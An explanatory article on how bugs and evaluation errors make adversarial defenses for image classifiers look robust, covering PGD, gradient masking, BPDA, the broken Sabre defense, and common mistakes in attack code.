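# Implementation bugs and evaluation errors in adversarial defenses

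## How can a mistake in the test make a defense look robust?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. A classifier (a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes) may label a photograph of a cat correctly, then call it a truck after every pixel has changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known about this effect in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed hundreds of defenses, which are meant to keep a model's answers correct under attack by changing the model, its training, or the way it handles inputs.

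Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) write in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of these defenses worked as reported. Sometimes the idea behind the defense was bad. In other cases, a mistake in the evaluation code inflated the published figure.

### What a robustness test measures

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for the input x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is normally the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to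 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps.

Testers report two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it for its public ranking of defenses, is the share it classifies correctly under every change that the budget allows. Testers can't check every change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which rules it out for networks of useful size. Instead, they run an attack, which searches for one damaging change per image, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound. If the model still classifies 60% of the images correctly, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may show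 that it is far lower.

The tester normally has white-box access, which means knowing the model's structure, its weights and how the defense works. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its taxonomy of attacks that the purpose is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Cryptographers have likewise long held that a method should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. White-box access also lets the tester compute gradients.

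### One step of the standard attack

Gradients drive projected gradient descent, or PGD, the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of the field. It tries to make the model's loss as large as possible within the budget. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class y. One step turns the current version of the image, $x_t$, into the next:

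$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

$f(x_t)$ is the model's output on the current image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, giving +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly 0. The step size α sets how far each value moves. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

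With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value of 0.500 whose gradient stays positive moves to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and 0.531 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but the projection returns it to 0.531. A value with a gradient of 0.000001 moves just as far as one with a gradient of 5, but a value with a gradient of exactly 0 never moves.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence for trusting this procedure. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached a similar final loss every time, which suggests that a gradient attack would not find a much higher one. But the networks they tested were either ordinary or trained on adversarial examples. The result does not carry over to a network with an unusual new component in front of it, and most defenses add such a component.

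### One image through the test

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes a standard evaluation on small grayscale images of clothing, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 in one setting.

The program loads the boot and its label and converts the pixel values from the 0-to-255 scale to the 0-to-1 scale. If it mistakenly skipped this conversion but kept ε at 0.1, the attacker could change each pixel by only a tenth of one brightness step, which is almost nothing. Durgule's models take raw pixels, but many others expect normalized ones (shifted and rescaled by the average and spread of the dataset). The same ε then allows a different amount of change if it is applied after normalization instead of before.

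The boot image now passes through the defense and then the model, and the attack has to target both together. If the code attacks the bare model and only then runs the finished images through the defended one, it measures how well adversarial examples transfer from one system to another. Next, the program computes the loss and its gradient for each pixel. If some component has no useful derivative, or the arithmetic overflows, the gradient comes out as zeros or noise, often with no error message.

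The step size α is 0.025, a quarter of the budget. Over 20 steps a pixel can move 0.5 in total, enough to cross the allowed interval (0.2 wide) two and a half times. Fewer or shorter steps may leave the search unfinished, and a wrong sign sends it away from the adversarial examples. Projection and clipping after each step keep the boot image within the allowed limits. If they cut too much, the attack has a smaller budget than the paper states.

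Durgule also restarts the attack three times from random points, so by now it has visited many versions of the boot, and the program has to submit one of them. Durgule picks the version that is worst for the model. Code that returns the last version instead can discard a success at step 12 that step 13 undid. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) matched known failures to individual lines of a general attack algorithm and found this fault in four widely used attack libraries.

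The last step is to count the images that the defended model still labels correctly after the attack. The resulting percentage depends on which images are included. If a model has 84% clean accuracy and half of the images it classified correctly survive the attack, its robust accuracy over the whole test set is 42%, but "50% survived the attack" would also be true of the correctly classified images. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack causes an error, is ambiguous in the same way because papers differ on whether to include images the model already got wrong.

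### Why a failed attack looks like a robust model

A bug in an ordinary accuracy test usually makes the measured accuracy drop sharply. If the loading code scrambles the labels of a ten-class dataset, for example, accuracy falls to about 10%, and the programmer looks for the bug.

A bug in the attack can make a weak model look robust. Suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and a sound attack would fool it on 900 of those, leaving a robust accuracy of 2%. Now suppose a bug sets every gradient to zero. The attack still runs to the end, but each image stays at its random starting point. Perhaps ten are misclassified by luck, and the program prints 91%. A model that really was robust could produce the same output, which is why Zimmermann and colleagues compare evaluating a defense to proving that something is impossible, and say evaluators should start by assuming the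 defense does not work. They also propose planting an adversarial example on purpose to see whether the attack finds it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal and warn that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them.

Mistakes can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Omitting the projection, for example, removes the attacker's budget limit, so the defense scores close to 0%. But an author has much more reason to look for an error after seeing 0% than after seeing 91%.

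A successful attack does not require such trust, because anyone can check that each altered image lies within the budget, run the defended model on the images and count the errors. This works however messy the attack code is. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a set of 75 defenses for AI agents to break, relies on this by using only the model's accuracy on the images that the agent submits as the score. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker needs only one that does.

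The problem extends beyond image classifiers under attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports it for defenses meant to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's training images. These defenses had appeared to protect privacy when tested with fixed attacks at fixed settings.

### Gradient masking, BPDA and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. The gradients may be too small, too noisy or point the wrong way. A defender can cause this unintentionally, as *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes in its critique of the CLEVER robustness score. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to one decimal place before classification. Values of 0.54 and 0.545 both become 0.5, so the loss is flat, the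 gradient is zero, and PGD doesn't change the pixel. Yet a perturbation budget of 0.031 allows a value of 0.571, which rounds to 0.6. The network would then receive a change of 0.1, about three times the budget. Rounding has made this pixel easier to attack, but the failure of PGD makes the defense look robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term, got around masking by building adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferring them to the defended one. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

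Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) comes from the same paper. The attacker leaves the component that blocks the gradient unchanged when the model computes its answer, but uses the slope of a simpler function when the program works backward to the gradient. Because rounding changes a value very little, the simpler function can be the one that just returns its input, which has a slope of 1. The pixel at 0.54 now gets a gradient, and if that gradient is positive, two steps of 2/255 raise the pixel to 0.556, which rounds to 0.6. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. If a component already has a good gradient, BPDA can replace it with a worse one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that this had happened in the tests of a defense named Sabre.

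An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, based on how that defense works. Using BPDA against a rounding layer is a simple example. The alternative is a stock attack, which is run unchanged on every defense. The best known stock test is AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and an attack that uses no gradients. It needs no tuning and is a good test for ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues use it for their ranking, but they exclude defenses that have zero gradients, give randomized answers, or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard attack judges these reliably. Such defenses need a competent adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial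 Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen published defenses they examined, though the creators of nearly all of them had done their own adaptive evaluations. They also held that this work could not be automated, but *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that develop such attacks by themselves.

### Bug, bad measurement or new attack

When an attack breaks a defense, the cause may be a bug that makes the defense's code differ from what the paper describes. For example, a filter that should be smooth may have a jump in it, or a component may never run. Fixing the bug changes the model, so the published numbers no longer apply and someone has to measure its robustness again, which may turn out to be higher or lower.

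In other cases the defense is implemented as the paper describes, but the evaluation is at fault. Fixing the evaluation changes the reported robustness but not the model. The fault may lie in an attack library rather than in the paper's own code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they come to the best result that any known attack achieves, and one attack, a component of AutoAttack, got 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An evaluation can also mislead without any bug if the attack runs for too few steps. One defense that Pintor and colleagues re-examined, a combination of several networks, was originally evaluated with only ten steps of PGD. At that setting, 48% of their 100 test images survived, but with 100 steps none did.

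Breaking some defenses takes a new idea. Before BPDA was introduced in 2018, a careful tester could follow accepted practice on a defense with a rounding layer and still wrongly conclude that it was robust. It would be unfair to group that failure with a bug such as a sign error.

The line between correcting an evaluation error and devising an adaptive attack shifts over time. Attack techniques that were new in 2018 were routine by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses with tools already in the literature and called the problem "methodological rather than technical". Leaving out BPDA today when a component clearly needs it is an evaluation error. A small repair can also be an adaptive attack. One of Carlini's attacks on Sabre only disables one line of code while the attack runs and restores it for the final count, which repairs a faulty gradient and serves the same purpose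 as BPDA.

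## What happened when one line of Sabre's code was changed?

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024). Sabre is meant to clean each input before the classifier receives it, using what its full title calls "Adaptive Spectral Filtering and Input Reconstruction". Broadly, such a method splits an input into components of different frequency, weakens the ones likely to hold adversarial noise, and rebuilds the input from the rest. "Adaptive" here refers to the filter, not to adaptive attacks.

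Carlini broke four successive versions of Sabre's code that year, each time by changing a single line. He edited the authors' own files instead of reimplementing the defense, which removes the usual worry that an attacker has broken a poor copy.

### What the paper alone revealed

Two of the published results were impossible, which a reader could have worked out without running any code. Carlini (2024) explains both in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

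MNIST is a dataset of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits. Defenses for it usually allow the attacker to change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. Diallo and Patras also plotted accuracy for larger budgets and reported high accuracy at ε = 0.5. Carlini puts that accuracy at about 92.66% in the attack paper and "over 60%" in the essay. Both figures are far above roughly 10%, the most any model can reach at that budget.

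The proof takes a few lines. Every pixel value v lies between 0 and 1, so

$$|v - 0.5| \le 0.5.$$

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore move every pixel to 0.5, which turns every image into the same solid gray square. The model has to give this square some label, such as "7", so it is right only on the sevens. If the test set has equal numbers of the ten digits, robust accuracy is at most 10%.

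A defense that answers at random does no better. If it labels the gray square as digit k with probability $p_k$, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} p_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{10},$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The equal class sizes matter slightly. In general the limit is the share of the largest class, and the MNIST test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a model that calls the gray square a "1" would score 11.35%. Training, architecture and filtering play no part in the argument.

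At ε = 0.49, a black pixel can rise only to 0.49 and a white one can fall only to 0.51, so a model could in principle still tell them apart. The proof therefore shows that the measurement at 0.5 is wrong, but it doesn't establish how robust Sabre is at 0.3. The error at 0.5 does make the rest of the curve suspect, since the same attack code presumably produced all of it.

A larger budget puts a stricter limit on robust accuracy. At ε = 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other image. If the model outputs at least two different labels, the attacker can always pick an image that gets a wrong label, so robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini found a result that violates this limit in a paper from the same conference a year earlier, which reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by 2.5. Pixel values span a range of 1, so a budget of 2.5 is equivalent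 to a budget of 1.

Sabre's other impossible result was that accuracy rose under attack. In one row of a results table the defended model scored 83% on unmodified images and 94% on attacked ones. An attacker is always free to leave an image alone, because a change of zero is within any budget. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \text{clean accuracy}.$$

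A tester who kept the worse of the two results for each image would have reported 83% at most.

Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy rose because the defense removes noise from its inputs. That may well be what happened to those images, since a filter can make a picture easier to classify and a badly aimed attack can add to the effect. But the 94% is still not a valid measure of robustness. Carlini answered that if their explanation were true, an "attack" that returned the image unchanged would be stronger than the attacks in the paper.

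Carlini had made the gray-image argument in two earlier papers, one of them a checklist for evaluations like this one. The two anomalies suggest gradient masking, which Carlini investigated next.

### A wrapper that hid a working gradient

The released evaluation code ran Sabre's filter inside a BPDA wrapper:

`BPDAWrapper(lambda x, lambda_r: model.transform(x, lambda_r).float())`

`BPDAWrapper` made the attack use a stand-in for the filter's gradient. Carlini deleted that word and left the rest of the line unchanged. The attack then used the filter's own gradient, and Carlini reports that robust accuracy fell to 0%.

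BPDA is meant for steps that have no useful gradient, and Sabre's filter had one, as the success of the attack that followed it shows. Including BPDA was still an understandable choice, because it is standard advice for steps that remove noise. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat the step as doing nothing on the backward pass.

A small example shows how much damage an unneeded wrapper can do. In it, a filter replaces each of two neighboring pixels with their average, a crude way to remove fine noise, and the classifier's loss is three times the first filtered value minus the second. Both filtered values equal the average, so the loss is twice the average and the true gradient is +1 for each pixel. PGD raises both pixels, and with a budget of 0.031 the loss goes up by 0.062.

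Now suppose BPDA treats the filter as if it returned its input. The gradient becomes +3 for one pixel and −1 for the other, so PGD raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The average stays the same, and the loss doesn't change no matter how many steps PGD takes. The attack keeps producing the kind of fine, pixel-to-pixel difference that the filter is designed to remove, and the tester sees a defense that appears robust to adversarial noise.

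Sabre's real filter is more complicated than an average of two pixels, but this example shows why an identity approximation works poorly with a smoothing defense. The approximation is least accurate for the part of the perturbation that the defense removes.

### The rounding function

When Carlini told Diallo and Patras about the bug, they said the first release of their code had been incomplete, and they released a new version. Carlini wrote that code is allowed to be buggy, especially after someone has cleaned it up for release. But the new version contained a component, not described in the paper, that rounded the pixel values.

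How coarsely it rounded depended on the attacker's budget. The code set the number of decimal places, d, by the formula

$$d = \max\big(\min(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor - 1,\ 1),\ 0\big),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, 1.25ε is about 0.039 and its logarithm is about −1.4, which rounds down to −2. The formula gives d = 1, so the defense rounds each value to one decimal place. For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the logarithm is about −0.43, which rounds down to −1, and d = 0. The defense then rounds each pixel to 0 or 1.

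These two settings have very different effects. On MNIST, most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, and rounding undoes both changes. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the halfway mark, and these lie mostly along the edges of the strokes. Rounding might give some real protection here, but only because the images are already nearly black and white.

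CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate shades. With one decimal place, the rounding thresholds are 0.1 apart, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, and the attack can push any value within 0.031 of a threshold across it. If the values are spread evenly, that is about 63% of them. Each crossing changes the network's input by 0.1, so rounding amplifies the attack on those pixels.

An attacker still has to find out which way to change the input, and the bug affects this step. Ordinary rounding is flat between its jumps, so its gradient there is zero. The new function, `diff_round`, is evidently meant to round with a usable derivative. It tilts the flat parts using a small number called the error coefficient, written c below, but it tilts them downward.

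To see this, let x be a pixel value and multiply it by $s = 10^d$ to get u = sx. Let N be the whole number that u should round to. Exact rounding removes the difference u − N. With the error coefficient, the function removes (1 + c)u − N instead, which leaves

$$u - \big[(1+c)u - N\big] = N - cu.$$

Dividing by s to return to the original scale gives the rounded pixel value

$$r(x) = \frac{N}{s} - cx.$$

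Between two jumps N does not change, so the slope there is

$$\frac{dr}{dx} = -c.$$

If c is positive, the function falls slowly between jumps and rises at each one. Overall, it rises by 1 − c, which is nearly 1, as its input goes from 0 to 1. But its derivative is negative everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

For example, with c = 0.01 and rounding to one decimal place, the function maps a pixel at 0.540 to 0.5 − 0.0054 = 0.4946. At 0.542 it returns slightly less, 0.49458. At 0.556 the pixel rounds up to 0.6, and the function returns 0.59444. If a larger input to the network would raise the loss, the attacker should increase the pixel to 0.556, which raises the function's output by 0.0998. But the computed gradient points down, so PGD moves the pixel to its lower limit of 0.509, where the function returns 0.4949, a gain of 0.0003.

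A small c doesn't prevent this, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. The gradient is technically correct, since a tiny change to the pixel in the direction it gives does increase the loss. But steps of 2/255 are much too large for the gradient to be useful, because the jumps matter most at that scale.

Because the slope is −c at every pixel, the whole gradient is reversed. PGD on this model therefore tends to push values over the halfway marks in the direction that helps the classifier, which is one way accuracy can rise under attack.

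Carlini's second break wrapped the rounding function in BPDA, which reduced robust accuracy to below the baseline. The essay's baseline is an ordinary model with no defense, so by that measure the repaired Sabre was worse than no defense. BPDA was the right tool for the rounding step, although it had been the wrong one for the smooth filter.

### The wait for a third version

Carlini sent this attack to Diallo and Patras about six weeks before publishing. By Carlini's account, they answered that the fix was incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. That fits the arithmetic above, since the rounding step helps least on photographs. But Diallo and Patras did not supply the adjusted code, describe it, or say where the paper covered it. Carlini sent six emails, then asked the conference's program chairs for help, without success, and published on 6 May 2024, two weeks before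 the conference.

A patch of about 300 lines arrived at the end of May. It changed the defense more widely than the earlier repair had, again in ways the paper did not document. Carlini broke the patched defense by commenting out one line, the rounding step, while the attack ran, and reports a resulting robust accuracy of 0%.

Removing the rounding line gave PGD a smooth path through the rest of the defense. The line was restored for the final count, so the test was fair. The images PGD had found still fooled the model, and the rounding step did so little against them that an attacker could ignore it.

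### One minus sign

An even smaller change broke another version of the code. Carlini demonstrated this in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a notebook (an interactive program file) that the defense's authors had supplied to train their model. Carlini did not name the defense in the talk, but the conference, the year and the break all match Sabre.

The model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92%. The supplied attack, which followed the gradient uphill, raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reasoned that following the gradient downhill should lower it. Negating the step size, a one-character change, brought accuracy down to 5%.

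The 100% accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds because the demonstration attacked only a subset of the test images. On 20 images, for example, a model with 92% accuracy would get every one right about one time in five by chance. But chance can't explain the drop to 5%. The negated attack found adversarial examples for nearly all the images it tried, which would be impossible if the defense were sound.

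Carlini joked in the talk that the trick "makes no sense". The rounding function would make sense of it, provided that this version still contained one like it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded values. The program multiplies it by the slope −c to get −cg. Ordinary PGD steps in the direction of sign(−cg), which is −sign(g). Negating the step gives

$$-\,\mathrm{sign}(-c\,g) = \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

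and this is the same step that BPDA would take if it treated rounding as a function that returns its input. On this reading the minus sign and the BPDA wrapper are one repair written in two ways. The same holds when the filter comes before the rounding, because −c is a single number that multiplies the whole gradient.

### Which defense did the paper evaluate?

Diallo and Patras defended the omissions by saying that the missing details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Both points have some merit, since no paper describes every line of its code. Carlini answered that if the rounding step is inessential, Sabre should be secure without it, which it isn't, and that if the step is essential, the paper should have described it.

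Without rounding, Sabre's robust accuracy was 0%, so any robustness that the later versions had must have come from the parts that the paper omitted. The original experiments may have already included the rounding, in which case the paper reports results for a defense that it does not fully describe. Or the authors may have added it afterward, in which case the published results are for the version that scored 0%.

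One piece of circumstantial evidence supports the authors' statement that their first release was incomplete. The paper's accuracy rose from 83% to 94% under attack, and a reversed gradient is more likely to cause such a rise than an unneeded BPDA wrapper, which mostly makes an attack ineffective. The rounding may therefore have been there from the start. That would explain the paper's numbers but not make them any better, because a reversed gradient is as much an evaluation error as a hidden gradient.

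The changing code also limits the claim that Carlini refuted the paper, since each break applies to one version and a fifth might, in principle, be robust. But by then the burden of proof had shifted, because readers could not build the later versions from the published text, and the evidence for each version's robustness had come from an attack that a one-line edit made far stronger. The gray-image bound and the rise under attack apply to the published paper regardless of the code.

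The computer science bibliography dblp lists Diallo and Patras's Sabre paper with no correction attached. Bibliographies do not always record corrections, so this is weak evidence that none exists, but a reader who finds the paper there gets no warning.

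## Which mistakes in attack code make it miss adversarial examples?

Sabre's tests went wrong because the attack followed a bad gradient. Even with a correct gradient, an attack can miss adversarial examples if its code mishandles the perturbation budget, the step or the final output. These mistakes are often in a single line of code, and most raise no error message.

### A budget in the wrong units

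For classifiers that expect normalized inputs, the loading code subtracts the dataset's average μ from each pixel value x and divides by the standard deviation σ:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For the red channel of CIFAR-10, μ is about 0.491 and σ about 0.247. When an attack changes z by some amount, the pixel itself changes by σ times that amount. A programmer who sets ε = 8/255 and applies it to z therefore gives the attacker

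$$0.247 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{2}{255},$$

which is two brightness steps instead of eight. An image whose nearest adversarial example lies five steps away will count as robust, and the paper will report the result "at ε = 8/255". Printing ε doesn't expose the error, because the number is right and only its unit is wrong.

One remedy is to move the normalization inside the model, so that the attack works on raw pixels. The other is to divide the budget ε by σ, which gives 0.031/0.247 ≈ 0.127. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, defines the budget on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and divides it by σ whenever the model expects standardized inputs. The step size α needs the same conversion. If the programmer converts ε but leaves α at 2/255, ten steps move z by at most 0.078, or 62% of the allowed 0.127.

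An attack is also weaker than intended if its perturbation budget isn't converted to the model's input scale. Some models take inputs from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so an unconverted budget of 8/255 allows a change equivalent to only 4/255 on the narrower scale.

Researchers can state a budget in normalized units if they make the units clear. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested classifiers that detect phishing pages and network intrusions. The inputs are measurements with no common scale, so the paper gives the budget as up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

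### Clipping and projection

Normalization can also break the clipping that keeps pixel values valid after each PGD step. In the red channel of CIFAR-10, black becomes z = −1.99 and white becomes z = 2.06. Clipping z to the range 0 to 1, as the code would for raw pixels, raises every brightness below 0.491 to 0.491 and lowers every brightness above 0.738 to 0.738.

The consequences depend on whether the code clips or projects last. Suppose a pixel is at 0.200 (z = −1.18), the correctly converted budget is 0.127, and the gradient step would darken the pixel.

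If clipping comes last, the step and the projection give z = −1.31, which the clip raises to 0, a brightness of 0.491. The pixel has then moved by 0.291, more than nine times the budget. The model may well misclassify such a washed-out image, which would make the attack look strong.

If projection comes last, the clip again gives 0, and the projection brings the value back to z = −1.05, a brightness of 0.231. This is within the budget, but the pixel is now lighter by the full 0.031, when following the gradient would have made it darker. Every pixel below 0.460 also becomes lighter, and every pixel above 0.769 becomes darker, regardless of its gradient. The attack can steer only the pixels in between, so it produces much the same low-contrast image whatever the model's gradient is, and the tester measures high robust accuracy.

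With the usual budget ε on each pixel, an attack can clip to the budget and to the valid pixel range in either order, as long as the limits are correct. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that both orders return the nearest allowed point. Each pixel has to stay between max(0, x − ε) and min(1, x + ε), where x is its original value.

Order does matter when the pixels share one budget. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes must not exceed ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, two pixels start at 0.95 and 0.50, and a step would raise both by 0.2. The first pixel can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches white.

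| Method | Change to first pixel | Change to second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, then clip | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| Clip, then project | 0.024 | 0.097 | 0.121 |
| Exact projection | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.137 |

If the loss rises equally with both pixels, either shortcut loses about 11% of the step's possible gain. Neither breaks the budget, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* confirms that this holds for ℓ2 in general. *Mind the box* (2021) compared the same attacks with the shortcut and with the exact projection under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost all cases.

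Attacks that add random noise lose strength when the noisy image is clipped to the valid pixel range, as *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) explains. On an MNIST digit, where most pixels are black, about half of the noise would push pixels below zero. Clipping removes that half, which leaves roughly 71% of the intended ℓ2 size. The paper's algorithm scales the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping.

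### Returning the last step

PGD takes steps of a fixed size, so it can step over a peak in the loss and back again. Suppose only one pixel matters. The pixel starts at 0.500, the step size is 0.008, the loss peaks at 0.521, and the model misclassifies the image whenever the pixel is between 0.518 and 0.526.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
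| Pixel value | 0.508 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.516 |
| Model's answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |

The attack finds an adversarial example four times, but code that returns the value from step 10 reports that the image survived. With nine or eleven steps, it would have reported that the attack succeeded.

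Pintor and colleagues found this fault in CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. When they re-ran the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each network layer, the attack reached an adversarial example and then discarded it for 23% of the images. The figure was 33% for a defense that randomly transforms its input, 12% for a malware detector, and zero for both an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one.

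Both image defenses make the loss jump about from one point to the next, so the last step is little better than a random pick from the path. On k-Winners-Take-All, 67 of 100 images survived the original test. If the 23 discarded successes are all among those 67, as they should be for a model without randomness, keeping them would have cut robust accuracy to 44% at no extra computing cost. (The full repair, which also smoothed the gradients and added steps, brought it to 9%.)

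It is debatable whether returning only the last step's result is a bug. Tramèr and colleagues describe the standard procedure as taking N steps and using the result of the last one, and the libraries follow it. But that procedure is wrong for a robustness test, because one adversarial example anywhere on the path is enough to show that the image isn't safe. Pintor and colleagues suggest wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point so far, which avoids editing the library.

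### Steps too small to matter

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" proposed a defense that tries to detect adversarial inputs and tested it with a custom version of PGD. This version left out the sign function and multiplied the raw gradient by the step size, so pixels with small gradients barely moved.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the gradient of the usual loss can be 0.00001 or smaller when a model is confident, and as large as 1 when it is uncertain. If an attack multiplies the raw gradient by a step size of 0.01, a pixel with a gradient of 0.00001 moves by 0.0000001 per step. It would need about 310,000 steps to use up a budget of 0.031, and the original test ran 50. If the attack used only the gradient's sign, the pixel would move by 0.01 per step and use up the budget in four steps.

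Pintor and colleagues repeated the original test on one of the defense's detectors and got 77% robust accuracy. When they restored the sign and doubled the steps to 100, robust accuracy fell to 1%. The whole drop can't be attributed to the sign, but doubling the steps alone could hardly have helped where the gradient is that small. Robust accuracy for Deep Neural Rejection, another detector tested without the sign, fell from 75% to 3%, though that repair also included a new loss function.

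In the published results, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with an alternative loss whose gradients vary much less in size. Tramèr and colleagues normally see a difference of at most a few percentage points, so they read the code. The defense's developers then told them that the omission was intentional. If so, the code had no implementation bug, but the evaluation was still wrong.

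### Too few steps

Ensemble Diversity, a defense that combines several networks, lost its 48% robust accuracy when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of ten. The original step size was 0.003, so ten steps could move a pixel by at most 0.030, just short of the 0.031 budget, and only if the gradient never changed sign.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the same defense at a smaller budget of 0.01, where accuracy also started at 48%, and recorded the effect of each change to the attack. Tripling the step size, originally a tenth of the budget, lowered accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Further steps had no effect, so a tester who stopped there would have reported 10%. Starting three times from random points gave 7%. PGD still failed on the last few images, so they switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back toward the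 original. That gave 5%, and repeating it gave 0%.

In earlier work, Rajhans and Khawarev had obtained the seemingly paradoxical result that ten steps of PGD did less damage than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε. They then varied PGD's step size on a small neural network and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. On network-intrusion data, the average accuracy was 0.713 under FGSM. Under PGD it fell as the step size grew, from 0.776 at a step size of 0.005 to 0.761 at 0.01, 0.724 at 0.02, 0.679 at 0.05 and 0.674 at 0.10.

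Their ten PGD steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.10, so PGD could not reach the limit for any larger budget, while FGSM reached it in one step. They treat the ten steps as equal to the full budget of 0.30 and attribute PGD's weakness to projection cutting the small steps short. The smallest step size they tried that can cover 0.30 in ten steps is 0.05, which is also where PGD overtakes FGSM. The short total distance therefore accounts for the pattern, and the same problem applies to images as much as to their tabular network data.

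They advise setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but the attack can then move the full distance ε only if every step goes in the same direction. The same setting made Ensemble Diversity look robust. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* also uses it, with ten steps from the unmodified image, so its robustness figures may be too high.

An attack that reaches the edge of its budget must still find the worst point there, and it can miss that point if it takes too few steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used working code to attack 42 widely used image networks with 10 steps and with 200, using five random starts and two step sizes each time. Of the images that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly, 60.1% survived the 10-step attack and 8.4% survived the 200-step attack.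 The extra steps lowered the survival rate by only 2 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 for 17 of the 42 networks.

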